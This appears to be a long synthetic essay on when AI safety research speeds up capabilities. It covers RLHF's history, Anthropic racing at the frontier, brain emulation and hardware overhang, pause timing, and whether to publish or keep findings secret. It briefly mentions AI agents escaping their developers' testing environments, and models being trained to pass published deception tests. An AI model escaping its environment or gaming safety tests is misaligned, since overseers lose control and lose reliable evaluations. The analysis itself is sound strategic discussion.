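Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only thing that set ChatGPT apart from GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment and had brought AGI 8 to 16 weeks closer, and he attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano estimated the effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have done about as well, because people were mainly reacting to the product's ease of use and to progress they hadn't noticed before.

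Two OpenAI models from 2022 allow a partial comparison between RLHF and simpler imitation training. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers people had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. Christiano considered the difference real but modest. Another commenter had found 002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better. Neither observation isolates the effect of RLHF, since the models may have had different underlying data and 002 had already learned from human ratings.

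The two sides also disagreed about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in early 2023. Habryka, relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, saw it as the kind of unsellable product companies would have had without RLHF. Another participant thought Microsoft had done the easier kind of training badly.

There is better evidence on who was developing the method. Learning from human ratings was an old idea, and Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had published a version in 2008. But very few groups applied it to large language models. Habryka noted that before ChatGPT no other company focused on capabilities had set up RLHF except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. DeepMind announced Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback, in September 2022, but Irving had moved there and worked on it. So for about five years, much of the progress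 came from one circle of people, many of whom cared about safety. Somebody outside it would surely have developed the method too, because a chatbot that follows instructions is worth a lot of money. Still, it seems plausible that the circle's work brought the method forward by a year or two, though nobody can test this.

Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did no good, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by making AI more capable. A reply in the same discussion pointed out that most science and engineering matters mainly by making things happen sooner, so an early discovery can do both good and harm, and somebody has to compare the two. That is right, but it also limits how far replaceability can excuse risky work. If others would have made the discovery soon afterward, making it first does less harm but also less good, so the harm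 can still outweigh the good.

### Ideas that AI builders need anyway

When choosing what to work on, Byrnes asks whether anyone could build AGI without a certain idea. If nobody could, somebody will find the idea before AGI exists, and alignment researchers can use it then. Publishing it early only gives them a head start, and it brings AGI closer. Byrnes therefore won't discuss some guesses about how AGI will work, even with other alignment researchers. He suggests that these researchers work on something else until a capabilities researcher publishes the answer, or plan for each possible answer.

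Byrnes's own work passes the test. He studies what reward an AI should pursue, a question AI builders mostly ignore, so the work may never happen unless somebody sets out to do it.

RLHF may not be essential to AGI, but companies would have developed it or something similar anyway, because they need some way to make models do what customers want. Developing it early was supposed to let alignment researchers move on to harder methods. But Christiano admits that most of the follow-up work didn't go well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected methods such as debate to show interesting results on models about 100 times smaller than necessary. He finds this the most convincing argument that the early work achieved little, because researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods better suited to small models.

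The test is less helpful for ideas that are useful for AGI but not essential. An alternative to attention that needs less compute, for example, might not appear before AGI if nobody looked for it. Publishing it could then bring AGI forward by the full amount of time the idea saves, because nobody else would have found it in time. Byrnes also believes that alignment theory takes years of calendar time, which is a reason to want the essential ideas early. Researchers could avoid needing them early by planning for every possible answer, but only if there aren't too many.

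### Safety-minded companies at the frontier

Christiano thought the more serious charge was that safety-minded people had helped to train large language models at all. Anthropic has trained them since 2021. In March 2023, the company argued that the most serious safety problems might appear only in AI close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It acknowledged that safety research could hasten dangerous technology, but said too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It had trained a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and released it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

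Some people thought this restraint would last. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post, reports that Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, had given the funder Dustin Moskovitz the impression that the company wouldn't "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", though this was never a firm public commitment. When Anthropic presented Claude 3 as better than its rivals in March 2024, critics objected that the company was either exaggerating or doing what it had led people to believe it wouldn't.

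By late 2026 Anthropic was no longer behind its competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which objected to letting the industry police itself, Karpf (2026) wrote in September that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's charts also show three stronger, unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model is well ahead of the company's best public model.

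It is hard to tell how much of this progress would have happened without Anthropic. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so without Anthropic the best available model might be only a few months behind. But its rivals might have moved more slowly without its competition. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, an economic model, finds that splitting the same resources among more firms makes them spend more on speed and less on safety, which raises the danger. A careful newcomer would have to be careful enough to offset this added danger.

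Anthropic doesn't seem to assume that other developers would soon discover everything it knows. When it removed evidence from METR's assessment, it said it was withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding the information would achieve little if those developers were about to discover it themselves, though Anthropic also has obvious commercial reasons for secrecy.

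A careful company might also do good without changing when AGI arrives. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers train, test and guard their models, which matters a great deal when several of them can build powerful AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Anthropic's defence holds only if it builds AI more safely than the company that would have taken its place, by enough to outweigh any speed it adds to the race.

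Amodei now wants the whole industry to slow down. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, he says that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. If Anthropic's progress does little harm because rivals would soon have matched it, then a delay by Anthropic alone gives the world little extra time, because the rivals would keep going, though it could still make Anthropic's own model safer. Other companies have to slow down too if everyone is to gain time, so *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. A commenter on the delay pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which helps whether or not its rivals wait.

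### Does holding back cause a sudden jump later?

Progress made early may be safer than the same progress made late. Christiano argued that if researchers avoid methods like RLHF, people will underestimate AI for longer, and progress will be faster and more abrupt once they realise what it can do. Slowing the growth of spending has a similar effect, since it would leave developers more room to scale up quickly later. He would much prefer that the training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion. He expected such effects to cancel most of the benefit of slowing down.

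Early time may also be less useful than late time. Christiano thought losing a week in 2018 did little harm, because so little work on reducing AI risk was being done. Amodei similarly says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't deceive much or act coherently on their own. He compares using them to study the alignment of later systems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

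Byrnes answers that bringing AGI forward by some number of years is like making every alignment researcher hibernate for that long. New concepts take years to develop and years more for a field to accept, and hiring ten times as many people doesn't make this ten times as fast. The sudden-jump argument also depends on predicting which bottleneck will be the last to hold up AGI. Byrnes thinks the world already has far more computing power than AGI needs, in which case adding more won't make its arrival any less abrupt. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that it would be better to hold back now and also agree not to rush later.

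A plan to go fast early and slow down late works only if developers do slow down. Byrnes expects slowing down to get harder near the end, when many powerful organisations can see that AGI is within reach. Early progress makes slowing down harder still if it brings in investors who expect the growth to continue.

The argument also applies better to spending than to ideas. Buying more chips today leaves somewhat less room for a sudden jump later, whereas a more efficient training method leaves more, because it makes every chip already installed more useful. RLHF had some of both effects, since it improved the models and also attracted money. But most spillover from safety research is ideas, so the worry about sudden jumps is often a reason to keep those ideas private.

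### How much does one idea matter?

Algorithmic progress has recently contributed more than computing power to the growth in AI capabilities, according to Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for proposed treaties that would monitor only large computing clusters and let developers share algorithms openly. A commenter replied that the strongest models could have used more, since the figure covers only "most" models.

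If knowledge produces most of the gains, leaks of knowledge are more dangerous in total than they would be in a field that depended mainly on chips, but any single idea may still matter little. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If twenty changes contributed equally to that 3.7, each improved efficiency by about 7%. Assuming the gains from data and from methods multiply, the field as a whole made that much progress every five or six weeks.

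However, small experiments can make an idea look less important than it is. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little at small scale and much more at large scale. In an invented example, a design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations, so they may have understated the value of better designs. A safety researcher who tests a new technique on a small model could likewise miss most of its spillover.

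Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies need it to test which ideas work, and a company that already has more ideas than it can test gains little from another untested one. A careful safety paper is more useful because its authors have already done some of the testing.

Meanwhile, AI agents are helping others reach the same discoveries sooner. If a rival's research now goes 1.9 times as fast, the speed-up METR estimated for Anthropic, a discovery that would have taken it a year takes about six months. But Amodei thinks extra time is most valuable during this same period, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. A safety researcher who publishes a useful idea today probably gives AI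 builders a shorter head start than Christiano did in 2017, but each day of that head start may do more harm.

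## In what order should the steps be taken?

Researchers who can't avoid making dangerous things may still be able to make them in a safer order, because the harm a discovery can do depends on what people already have when it arrives. A learning algorithm taken from the brain would have been of limited use when computers were slow, but an AI company could now try it on thousands of fast chips within days.

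The clearest published case for this is Eckersley and Sandberg's *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), which concluded that the danger of brain emulation probably depends on the order of the research leading up to it. They thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, while processors were still slow, because its effects would be more gradual. They also thought, with less confidence, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them.

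### Emulation on slow computers

If the first emulated person needed a billion-dollar supercomputer, there would be only a few emulations at first, and governments would have years to adapt while the price fell. If the same software arrived when any company could afford to run it, there might soon be millions of emulations, many thinking much faster than people. Computing power that is already available when the software arrives is called a hardware overhang.

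In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), Sandberg simulated 100,000 possible futures. In each, emulation arrived once there was enough affordable computing power, a scanner that could capture a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Sandberg then calculated how many emulations a million dollars could run at that point.

In the simulated futures where hardware arrived last, a million dollars could run at most one emulation. There was also plenty of warning, because emulations of small animals would already be working. When scanning or neuroscience arrived last, a million dollars could sometimes run billions of emulations. Hardware was last in 56% of the futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With a different set of data on computing prices, neuroscience was last in 51% and hardware in only 32%. Sandberg warns that most of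 the inputs are guesses.

Hardware has improved a great deal since then, but emulation would still be expensive. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a model of the brain's spiking neurons would need about 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that one with detailed electrical behaviour inside each neuron would need 10²². Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the simpler emulation would need $30 million of chips and the detailed one $300 billion, even if memory and communication between chips caused no delays. So if emulation worked tomorrow, it would arrive fairly gradually, as Eckersley and Sandberg hoped.

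Schons guesses that the first human emulation might arrive around 2048. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years until then, the simpler kind of emulation will cost about $70,000 to run and the detailed kind about $700 million. So the case for hurrying depends on how much detail an emulation needs, which nobody knows.

The argument also involves comparing early emulation with late emulation. That comparison is now more complicated because finishing the neuroscience early would also give AI developers the brain's algorithms early, and they already have the chips to use them. A 2023 Foresight Institute workshop considered speeding up emulation because AGI seemed closer than before. According to the workshop's account, earlier discussions of the spillover to AGI never reached a consensus.

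Computer security also matters. Eckersley and Sandberg considered emulation comparatively safe if computer owners could stop others from stealing processing time, and destabilising if they couldn't. AI agents that escape from their developers' testing environments are a bad sign for this kind of security.

### Scanning before understanding

Eckersley and Sandberg favored scanning first because it would increase the initial population of emulations. Sandberg points out that if the scanner arrives last, developers may make many emulations from only a few brains. The copies would then carry any flaws or political ambitions those people had, along with their skills. A store of scans from many people would make it easier to start with a varied group.

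Such a store is far out of reach. The Wellcome estimate for tracing a mouse brain puts human proofreading at $100–300 per neuron. At that rate, proofreading the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $9–26 trillion. Better software could remove most of this cost, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expects that scanning a human brain will always be a large physical undertaking. The first emulations will probably come from very few people, whatever order researchers choose.

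There is now a better reason to scan first. AI developers would want the rules by which neurons compute and change much more than a scan, so working out those rules last would delay the most dangerous intermediate product.

Finishing the neuroscience last would make brain emulation arrive more suddenly. Sandberg warns that the breakthrough may then come after most people have stopped watching the field because it has seemed stuck for so long. Meanwhile, hardware would have kept improving. To get both a varied population of emulations and a gradual arrival, scanning would have to come first, then the neuroscience, then affordable hardware. AI companies' demand for faster chips makes that order harder to achieve.

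### One dangerous transition or two

If emulation came first, people or the emulations themselves would probably still build a more powerful AI later. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* warns that the world would then face two dangerous transitions, and that the total risk could be higher than if AI had come first.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought emulation would probably make the first transition safer and could help with the second, from emulations to AI. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them. They might also be cleverer than ordinary people, and it is probably easier to control an AI whose abilities are closer to one's own. The group that led in emulation might be far enough ahead to develop AI without rushing. Still, Bostrom wasn't sure that two transitions would be safer than one.

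In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom also expected that attempts at emulation would first produce a distorted, roughly human mind by a cruder method, before anyone could copy a person accurately. He thought the research would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI even earlier.

Eth was more hopeful about emulation. To make an AI safe when it is written from scratch, people would have to work out how to give it any chosen values and how to specify human values, such as fairness. An emulation would start with human values, small copying errors might do little harm, and psychologists could screen it for antisocial tendencies. It would also be unlikely to take over at once, since none of the billions of people who already have human-level intelligence has done so.

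Eth mainly argued that emulations would be better than biological humans at making the later AI safe. They could think faster and give an AI far more feedback on its behaviour. People might also choose especially ethical candidates for the first emulations. But Eth accepted that this ethical advantage might not last if employers began copying the most profitable emulations, and that the resulting competition could make firms neglect safety.

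This comparison is partly out of date, because specifying human values no longer looks as hard as it did in 2017. Language models have since learned a good deal from ordinary text about what people mean by fairness. But no one has yet found how to make a powerful model act on those values reliably, and emulation would still help with that if it arrived in time.

Some invented numbers show how the two transitions and the risk of neuromorphic AI combine. Suppose AI written from scratch has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Emulation has a 5% chance, and if it goes well, the later AI has only a 10% chance. The total risk of starting with emulation is then

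1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%

That is better than 20%. But suppose a push for emulation sometimes produces neuromorphic AI instead, which has a 40% chance of causing catastrophe. Starting with emulation is then safer only if this happens less than about 22% of the time. Eth similarly supported faster emulation research only if it didn't make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first.

Eth thought nanoscale probes could meet this condition even though they would also help neuromorphic AI. Emulation and neuromorphic AI rely on similar research and might arrive close together, so a small speedup could change which came first. AI written from scratch relies on different research and might arrive much earlier or later, so the same speedup would rarely change its place in the order. This reasoning is sound if the gaps are as Eth supposed. But if AI written from scratch is now far ahead, the probes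 probably can't make emulation arrive first without a long pause in AI development.

### Waystations and how much restraint they need

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) uses "waystation" to mean an intermediate goal that makes the rest of the route to safe superintelligence easier. Examples include a global pause, an automated alignment researcher and whole brain emulation. An intermediate product can also be a waystation, but only if people choose to aim for it rather than producing it as a by-product.

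Carlsmith judges progress by three "security factors". Safety progress raises the limit on how powerful an AI developers can build safely. Risk evaluation measures how close they are to that limit, and capability restraint keeps them from crossing it. Carlsmith compares the problem to exploring a dark cave coated in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a lamp that melts the slime and a weak flashlight for finding it, and they must be able to stand still until the way is clear.

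The comparison with explorers suggests that a developer needs to be able to measure its model's dangerous abilities, and to stop, before the model becomes dangerous. It won't know when to stop without the measurements, and they are of little use if it can't stop.

Waystations differ greatly in how long AI development would have to slow down for anyone to reach them. The table draws on Carlsmith's comparisons.

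| Waystation | What it provides | Restraint needed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated alignment researchers | Fast, plentiful AI labour | Least, though extra time is still very valuable |
| Emulation developed with AI help | Fast labour with human values | Significant, but perhaps not a very long pause |
| Biological enhancement | Cleverer people working at human speed | Probably more than a decade |
| Never building superintelligence | No superintelligence to control | Permanent |

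In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith expects emulation to take longer than building capable automated researchers, even with a lot of AI help, because emulation depends on slow biological experiments. Carlsmith therefore considers automated alignment research more promising. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

Long pauses are hard to maintain because algorithms keep improving. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, but AI researchers working in secret could speed it up. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition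 could probably maintain a pause for at least a few years, but seriously doubts it could do so for decades.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. That delay might allow time for AI-assisted emulation or some biological enhancement. A three-year pause would probably be too short for either, but it could give automated alignment researchers much longer to work.

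### Making people cleverer instead

Bostrom wrote in the Conversation article that the most attractive route might be to improve human thinking first, through genetic engineering and better institutions. He accepted that cleverer people would also build AI sooner, but thought having more competent people in charge would be worth it. Leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to be disastrous if built soon, favour a global pause followed by human enhancement.

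Human enhancement has different hazards from emulation. A slightly cleverer person is useful but isn't a component that an AI company can copy, so partial success may bring early benefits with little leaking to AI companies. But Carlsmith points out that enhanced people could seek power for much the same reasons as a misaligned AI, and that their values might differ from everyone else's. How others would treat them also raises ethical questions.

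Biology also limits how soon enhancement could help. Children born with genetic enhancements would need about two decades to grow up and train as researchers. AI might shorten the early biological research, but it couldn't make the children grow up faster or let them think at the speed of a computer. Brain-computer interfaces could help adults sooner, though research on them may also reveal how the brain works. Enhancement therefore makes more sense as something to start early in case there is a long delay than as a plan for the next few years.

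### How long to stay in a dangerous stage

If an agenda has to pass through a dangerous stage, the length of the stage matters as much as the yearly danger. Suppose an intermediate product has a constant hazard h of escaping each year, and the stage lasts T years:

chance of escape = 1 − e^(−hT)

A short stage can be safer overall than a long one, even if it is five times as dangerous per day. A hazard rate of 10% a year for one year gives a 9.5% chance of harm, compared with 18% for a rate of 2% a year over ten years.

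The brief stage also leaves outsiders less time to use whatever escapes. In the ten-year case, outsiders would have the product for an average of about 11 months before the endpoint arrived, counting outcomes with no escape as zero. In the one-year case, the average is about 18 days.

The best way to shorten a dangerous stage is to do as much of the work as possible before it begins. Cutting a stage from ten years to one by rushing reduces the chance of escape only if the haste raises the yearly hazard less than tenfold. A team that skipped security checks to save time could easily lose the whole advantage of a shorter stage.

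Moving faster also does not reduce a danger that comes from the step itself. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* traces this distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which separates "state risk", the danger of remaining in a situation, from "step risk", the danger of leaving it. Switching on a misaligned superintelligence is a step risk, and more preparation may reduce it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) describes a rule from a 2021 model by Binder for choosing between the two. The rule is to wait until the proportional rate of increase in the chance of a safe transition no longer exceeds the background danger.

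For example, suppose a year of research would cut the step risk from 20% to 19%. The chance of success would rise from 80% to 81%, a relative gain of 1.25%. Carlsmith uses a figure of about 0.1% a year for existential risk from causes other than AI, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. Waiting is much riskier when a dangerous product is already in the laboratory. If the product has a 10% chance of escaping each year, and any escape would be catastrophic, the same year of research would add more risk than it removes.

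Bostrom's recommendation seems to conflict with this. Under many of the assumptions his paper considers, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. The paper considers only people alive today, who will die anyway if nothing changes. If they would live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching at once would raise their life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone exceeded 97%. Carlsmith calls leaving out future people "a morally glaring omission", and Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the paper's support for faster AI development abhorrent.

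Even someone who rejects that calculation could find a late pause useful, because researchers can learn more from the real system than from a weaker one. If developers can keep the system contained and its files safe, a year spent studying it may reduce the risk more than any year before it was built. Otherwise, they should pause before building it.

### Rules for ordering the work

Useful work with little spillover should usually come first. If the agenda later runs out of money, the world keeps the benefits and avoids most of the harm. In brain research, this favours mapping the innate drives before studying how the cortex learns. In automated alignment, it favours using existing models to test ways of checking AI research before training stronger models. But this rule can postpone the hardest question. A brain project might spend twenty years on harmless maps before finding out that scans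 can't capture what an emulation needs.

Slow work that money can't speed up should start early, so that a dangerous product doesn't sit waiting for it. Suppose a safeguard takes eight years to develop and the dangerous part of the project takes two. If both start together, the dangerous product sits in the laboratory for six years. If the risk of escape is 5% a year, there is a 26% chance of escape during that wait alone. Starting the dangerous part six years later removes the wait without delaying the end of the project.

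AI makes this rule more important, because it speeds up programming and data analysis more than experiments on living tissue. But some of the slowest experiments in neuroscience would reveal how neurons learn over hours and days, so starting them early would produce the most dangerous knowledge first. When the two rules conflict, the steps with low spillover should normally come first, because funders can give a late experiment more money but nobody can take back a published algorithm.

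Safeguards should also be ready before the step that needs them. For an AI model, these include secure storage and tests for dangerous abilities. A developer that plans to train on a model's internal signals should already have an independent way to check the result. Eth recommended speeding up safeguards instead of slowing the risky work, partly because fewer people work on safeguards and each can make more difference. Eth also feared that calls to slow down would provoke a backlash and that only careful researchers would follow them. These are good reasons to fund safeguards, but sometimes the risky work has to wait until they are ready. Some safeguards can only be tested on a dangerous system, and researchers should then start with the weakest system that shows the problem.

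The strictest rule is not to enter a dangerous stage without the means to finish. In the invented case used earlier to estimate an agenda's value, finishing was worth +40 and stalling midway −3. If those are the only two outcomes, a team needs at least a 7% chance of finishing to break even. It should estimate that chance again just before entering the dangerous stage, using what it has learned since the project began.

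Finishing the research takes time as well as money and staff. If AGI is likely to arrive before human emulation, even a well-funded and talented team can't expect to finish first. In that case, a reliable pause in AI development would have to come before the dangerous part of emulation research. A pause might also make leaks less harmful while it lasted, because developers couldn't legally use a stolen algorithm in a large training run. Secret projects might still use one.

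This advice conflicts with Eckersley and Sandberg's reason for hurrying, since chips could keep improving while emulation researchers waited. But many proposals for a pause would restrict advanced chips and the data centres that use them. If governments limited the growth of computing power as well as its use, they would slow AI and keep the hardware overhang from growing. A pause that did not limit chip production would give emulation researchers more time but make their eventual success more sudden.

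## Who should have access to the intermediate results?

Even a project that takes its steps in the safest order will probably produce something dangerous along the way, and the researchers then have to decide who may see it. They can publish everything, publish late or leave parts out, share the work with people they trust, or keep it secret. Each choice reveals some information and hinders the research in some way.

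| Arrangement | What outsiders still learn | What the research loses |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Everything, including methods and tools | Ideas that researchers avoid because they would have to share them |
| Delayed or partial publication | That the thing works, and some or all of the method later | Early criticism, and checks by people who need the missing parts |
| Trusted network | What members let slip or take to new jobs | Newcomers, unfamiliar critics and wide testing of tools |
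| Secrecy | What departing staff remember and what visible successes reveal | Collaborators, recruits, and donors who want to see results |

### Which findings to publish

In April 2023 the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed criteria for publishing interpretability findings. According to a comment under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one of their reasons for writing was H3, a language-model design that drew on induction heads. They thought publication did good as long as it didn't help capabilities more than alignment. Alignment probably needs many people building on each other's work, and researchers check their results more carefully when strangers will read them. They suggested sharing findings with high potential to advance capabilities with a few trusted people and organisations first, and publishing the rest widely.

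They judged a finding's potential mainly by how fundamental it is. Finding one more circuit of a familiar kind carries very little risk. Probes usually carry little risk too, because they rarely suggest a new architecture or way of training. The risky findings explain something basic about neural networks. For example, models seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap, which researchers call superposition. A breakthrough in understanding superposition might make models far easier to interpret, but it might also cut the computation a Transformer needs by a factor of ten.

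The advice on probes is outdated. Goodfire's researchers have since used probes to supply training rewards that take little compute, so a method for detecting something inside a model can now help developers train one.

Hobbhahn and Chan also asked researchers to consider which readers they need. Most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a few people working on similar problems, and a private document can reach many of them. A post on an alignment forum reaches more people, most of whom care about safety. A preprint or conference paper brings academic credit and new recruits, but most of its readers will be more interested in building better models than in safety. A forum post can also reach the whole field through one popular thread on social media.

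Most findings change little when published, but a few change a great deal. A group that has published five minor results without harm has therefore learned almost nothing about whether a major one would be safe. Hobbhahn and Chan didn't want this to frighten beginners, whose first unsupervised projects are very unlikely to be dangerous.

Some results deserve protection even if they wouldn't help anyone build a stronger model. If researchers publish all their tests for deception, developers can train models to pass those particular tests, and descriptions of them may end up in future models' training data. Either could make the tests less useful for safety, so Hobbhahn and Chan wanted to keep some in reserve.

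People who wanted more publication replied that interpretability has far fewer researchers than capabilities work, so a paper that helps both fields should speed up interpretability by a much larger proportion. That is a good argument for publishing ordinary findings, but it hardly applies to the rare one that gives thousands of capabilities researchers something they can use at once. Another reply was that anyone with a result too dangerous to publish should usually have worked on something else. That advice is sensible when a safer project would do as much good, but it doesn't help if, as one participant believed, aligning a model requires the same understanding as improving it. That participant wanted to understand language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that performed about as well as GPT-2. Anyone who could do that would surely know how to build better models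 too.

### Closing the work before it becomes dangerous

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued for keeping some of this work private in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. Soares supports interpretability and guessed in 2023 that it was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. But he expected a field successful enough to matter to find such insights before it had made AI safe, so he thought it would have to go private before it found them. He proposed a network across organisations whose members would share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learned to advance the frontier.

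He accepted that closing the field would slow it down and make it harder to grow. He also thought anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with open capabilities research, which does far more damage.

A commenter suggested keeping research private "once it feels like you're really getting somewhere", with confidentiality agreements, lists of trusted organisations, agreed security levels and perhaps a forum off the public internet. This plan depends on recognising the right moment, but the finding that convinces people they are getting somewhere may be the one they should have kept private, and its uses may take years to become clear. The commenter therefore wanted someone to start building and testing the network immediately, while a mistake would still do little harm.

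Another reply to Soares argued that interpretability research also produces software, which gets good because thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix small things. Secrecy therefore does more harm than it would seem to someone who expects one big insight to solve interpretability. The commenter imagined the world five years later and preferred one where capabilities were six months further ahead but everybody could easily look inside their models. The argument is convincing for general inspection software, which a small closed group would probably make badly. It is much weaker for an explanation of why one architecture learns faster than another, because a few people can work that out together and a rival can use it after reading one page.

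If the most worried researchers stop sharing their work, the fastest progress may come from people who think that more capable AI will be aligned automatically. On the other hand, a published insight may be worth more to AI builders than it used to be. One commenter, recounting a conversation with Oliver Habryka, said that trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, so capabilities researchers may look to interpretability for ideas instead.

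A larger network is also more likely to leak. If each member has a 1% chance per year of leaking something important, a network of ten has about a 10% chance of a leak in a year, and a network of a hundred has about a 63% chance. Many interpretability researchers work for companies that are trying to build the strongest models. They could keep Soares's promise only if their employers let them withhold findings from their own colleagues, and a company that pays for the research has little reason to allow that.

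### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

In its *2018 update* (2018), by Soares and colleagues, MIRI had already announced that most of its results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". They would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit for safety.

The research aimed at what MIRI called deconfusion, which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. In one project, researchers looked for a new basis for optimisation (a machine's search for good solutions) that would be easier to understand and align than the usual way of training neural networks. Soares didn't expect it to produce useful products soon, but he worried that nobody could predict what such ideas would lead to.

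He gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps an upper and a lower bound for every number in a calculation, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and if MIRI's ideas were like that, the institute should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. If MIRI's ideas were like probability theory, publishing them might speed up AI many years later, and the institute's researchers might not be able to tell which case they were in.

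Soares noted that this matters less if AGI is close, because deep new ideas would then have no time to influence how people build it. Some of his colleagues thought it might be close, but he didn't want a policy that was safe only if they were right.

The policy was also meant to help the researchers think. Many of them had been avoiding ideas whose effect on capabilities they hadn't yet considered. MIRI tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would leave without a slow approval process, and researchers reported thinking more freely and having wider-ranging discussions. Under the new policy, they could tell a colleague about an idea and consider its dangers before telling the world. These are the researchers' own impressions, and enjoying the retreats may have influenced them, but the effect is plausible. If it is real, openness can hinder research, a drawback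 missing from most arguments for publishing.

Soares thought outsiders would lose little if MIRI withheld its unfinished work. He compared that work to the hundreds of pages of laboratory notes in which Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism. Most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had condensed the notes into a few equations. MIRI would save the time it spent on explanation and could still decide later what to release and to whom.

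The institute expected this policy to have serious drawbacks, making it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get useful criticism, and show donors that its work deserved support. It had not adopted such a policy earlier because it had needed money and outreach more.

MIRI was still able to recruit. Its *2018 in review* (2019) reported three new research staff since its 2017 fundraiser, including Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer in Haskell, the language MIRI used for much of this work. MIRI expected to make six to eight hires by the end of 2019. But the research didn't solve the alignment problem. Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky came to regard their past alignment efforts as a failure, and in 2024 MIRI turned towards policy and outreach.

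Blaming secrecy for that would be unfair, because the problem is very hard and people working in the open haven't solved it either. Still, a closed programme that fails wastes more than an open one, because outsiders can't tell where it went wrong or avoid the same dead ends.

### Too isolated to solve it, too open to contain it

In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Benson-Tilsen argues that researchers can't learn to align AGI without learning new things about how AGI works. If they discuss those things widely, people building AI will pick them up, but if they don't, a small group is left with a problem too hard for it. According to the essay, neither approach has solved alignment, and openly discussing AGI's building blocks has also sped up AI.

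Benson-Tilsen includes some of MIRI's work in this criticism. Benson-Tilsen co-wrote a 2016 MIRI paper on logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner could give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. In the comments on the essay, Byrnes cited the paper as an example of work that nobody could publish if even a faint possibility of spillover ruled out publication. Benson-Tilsen agreed that the paper failed that standard and said that, with hindsight, it "probably shouldn't have been published".

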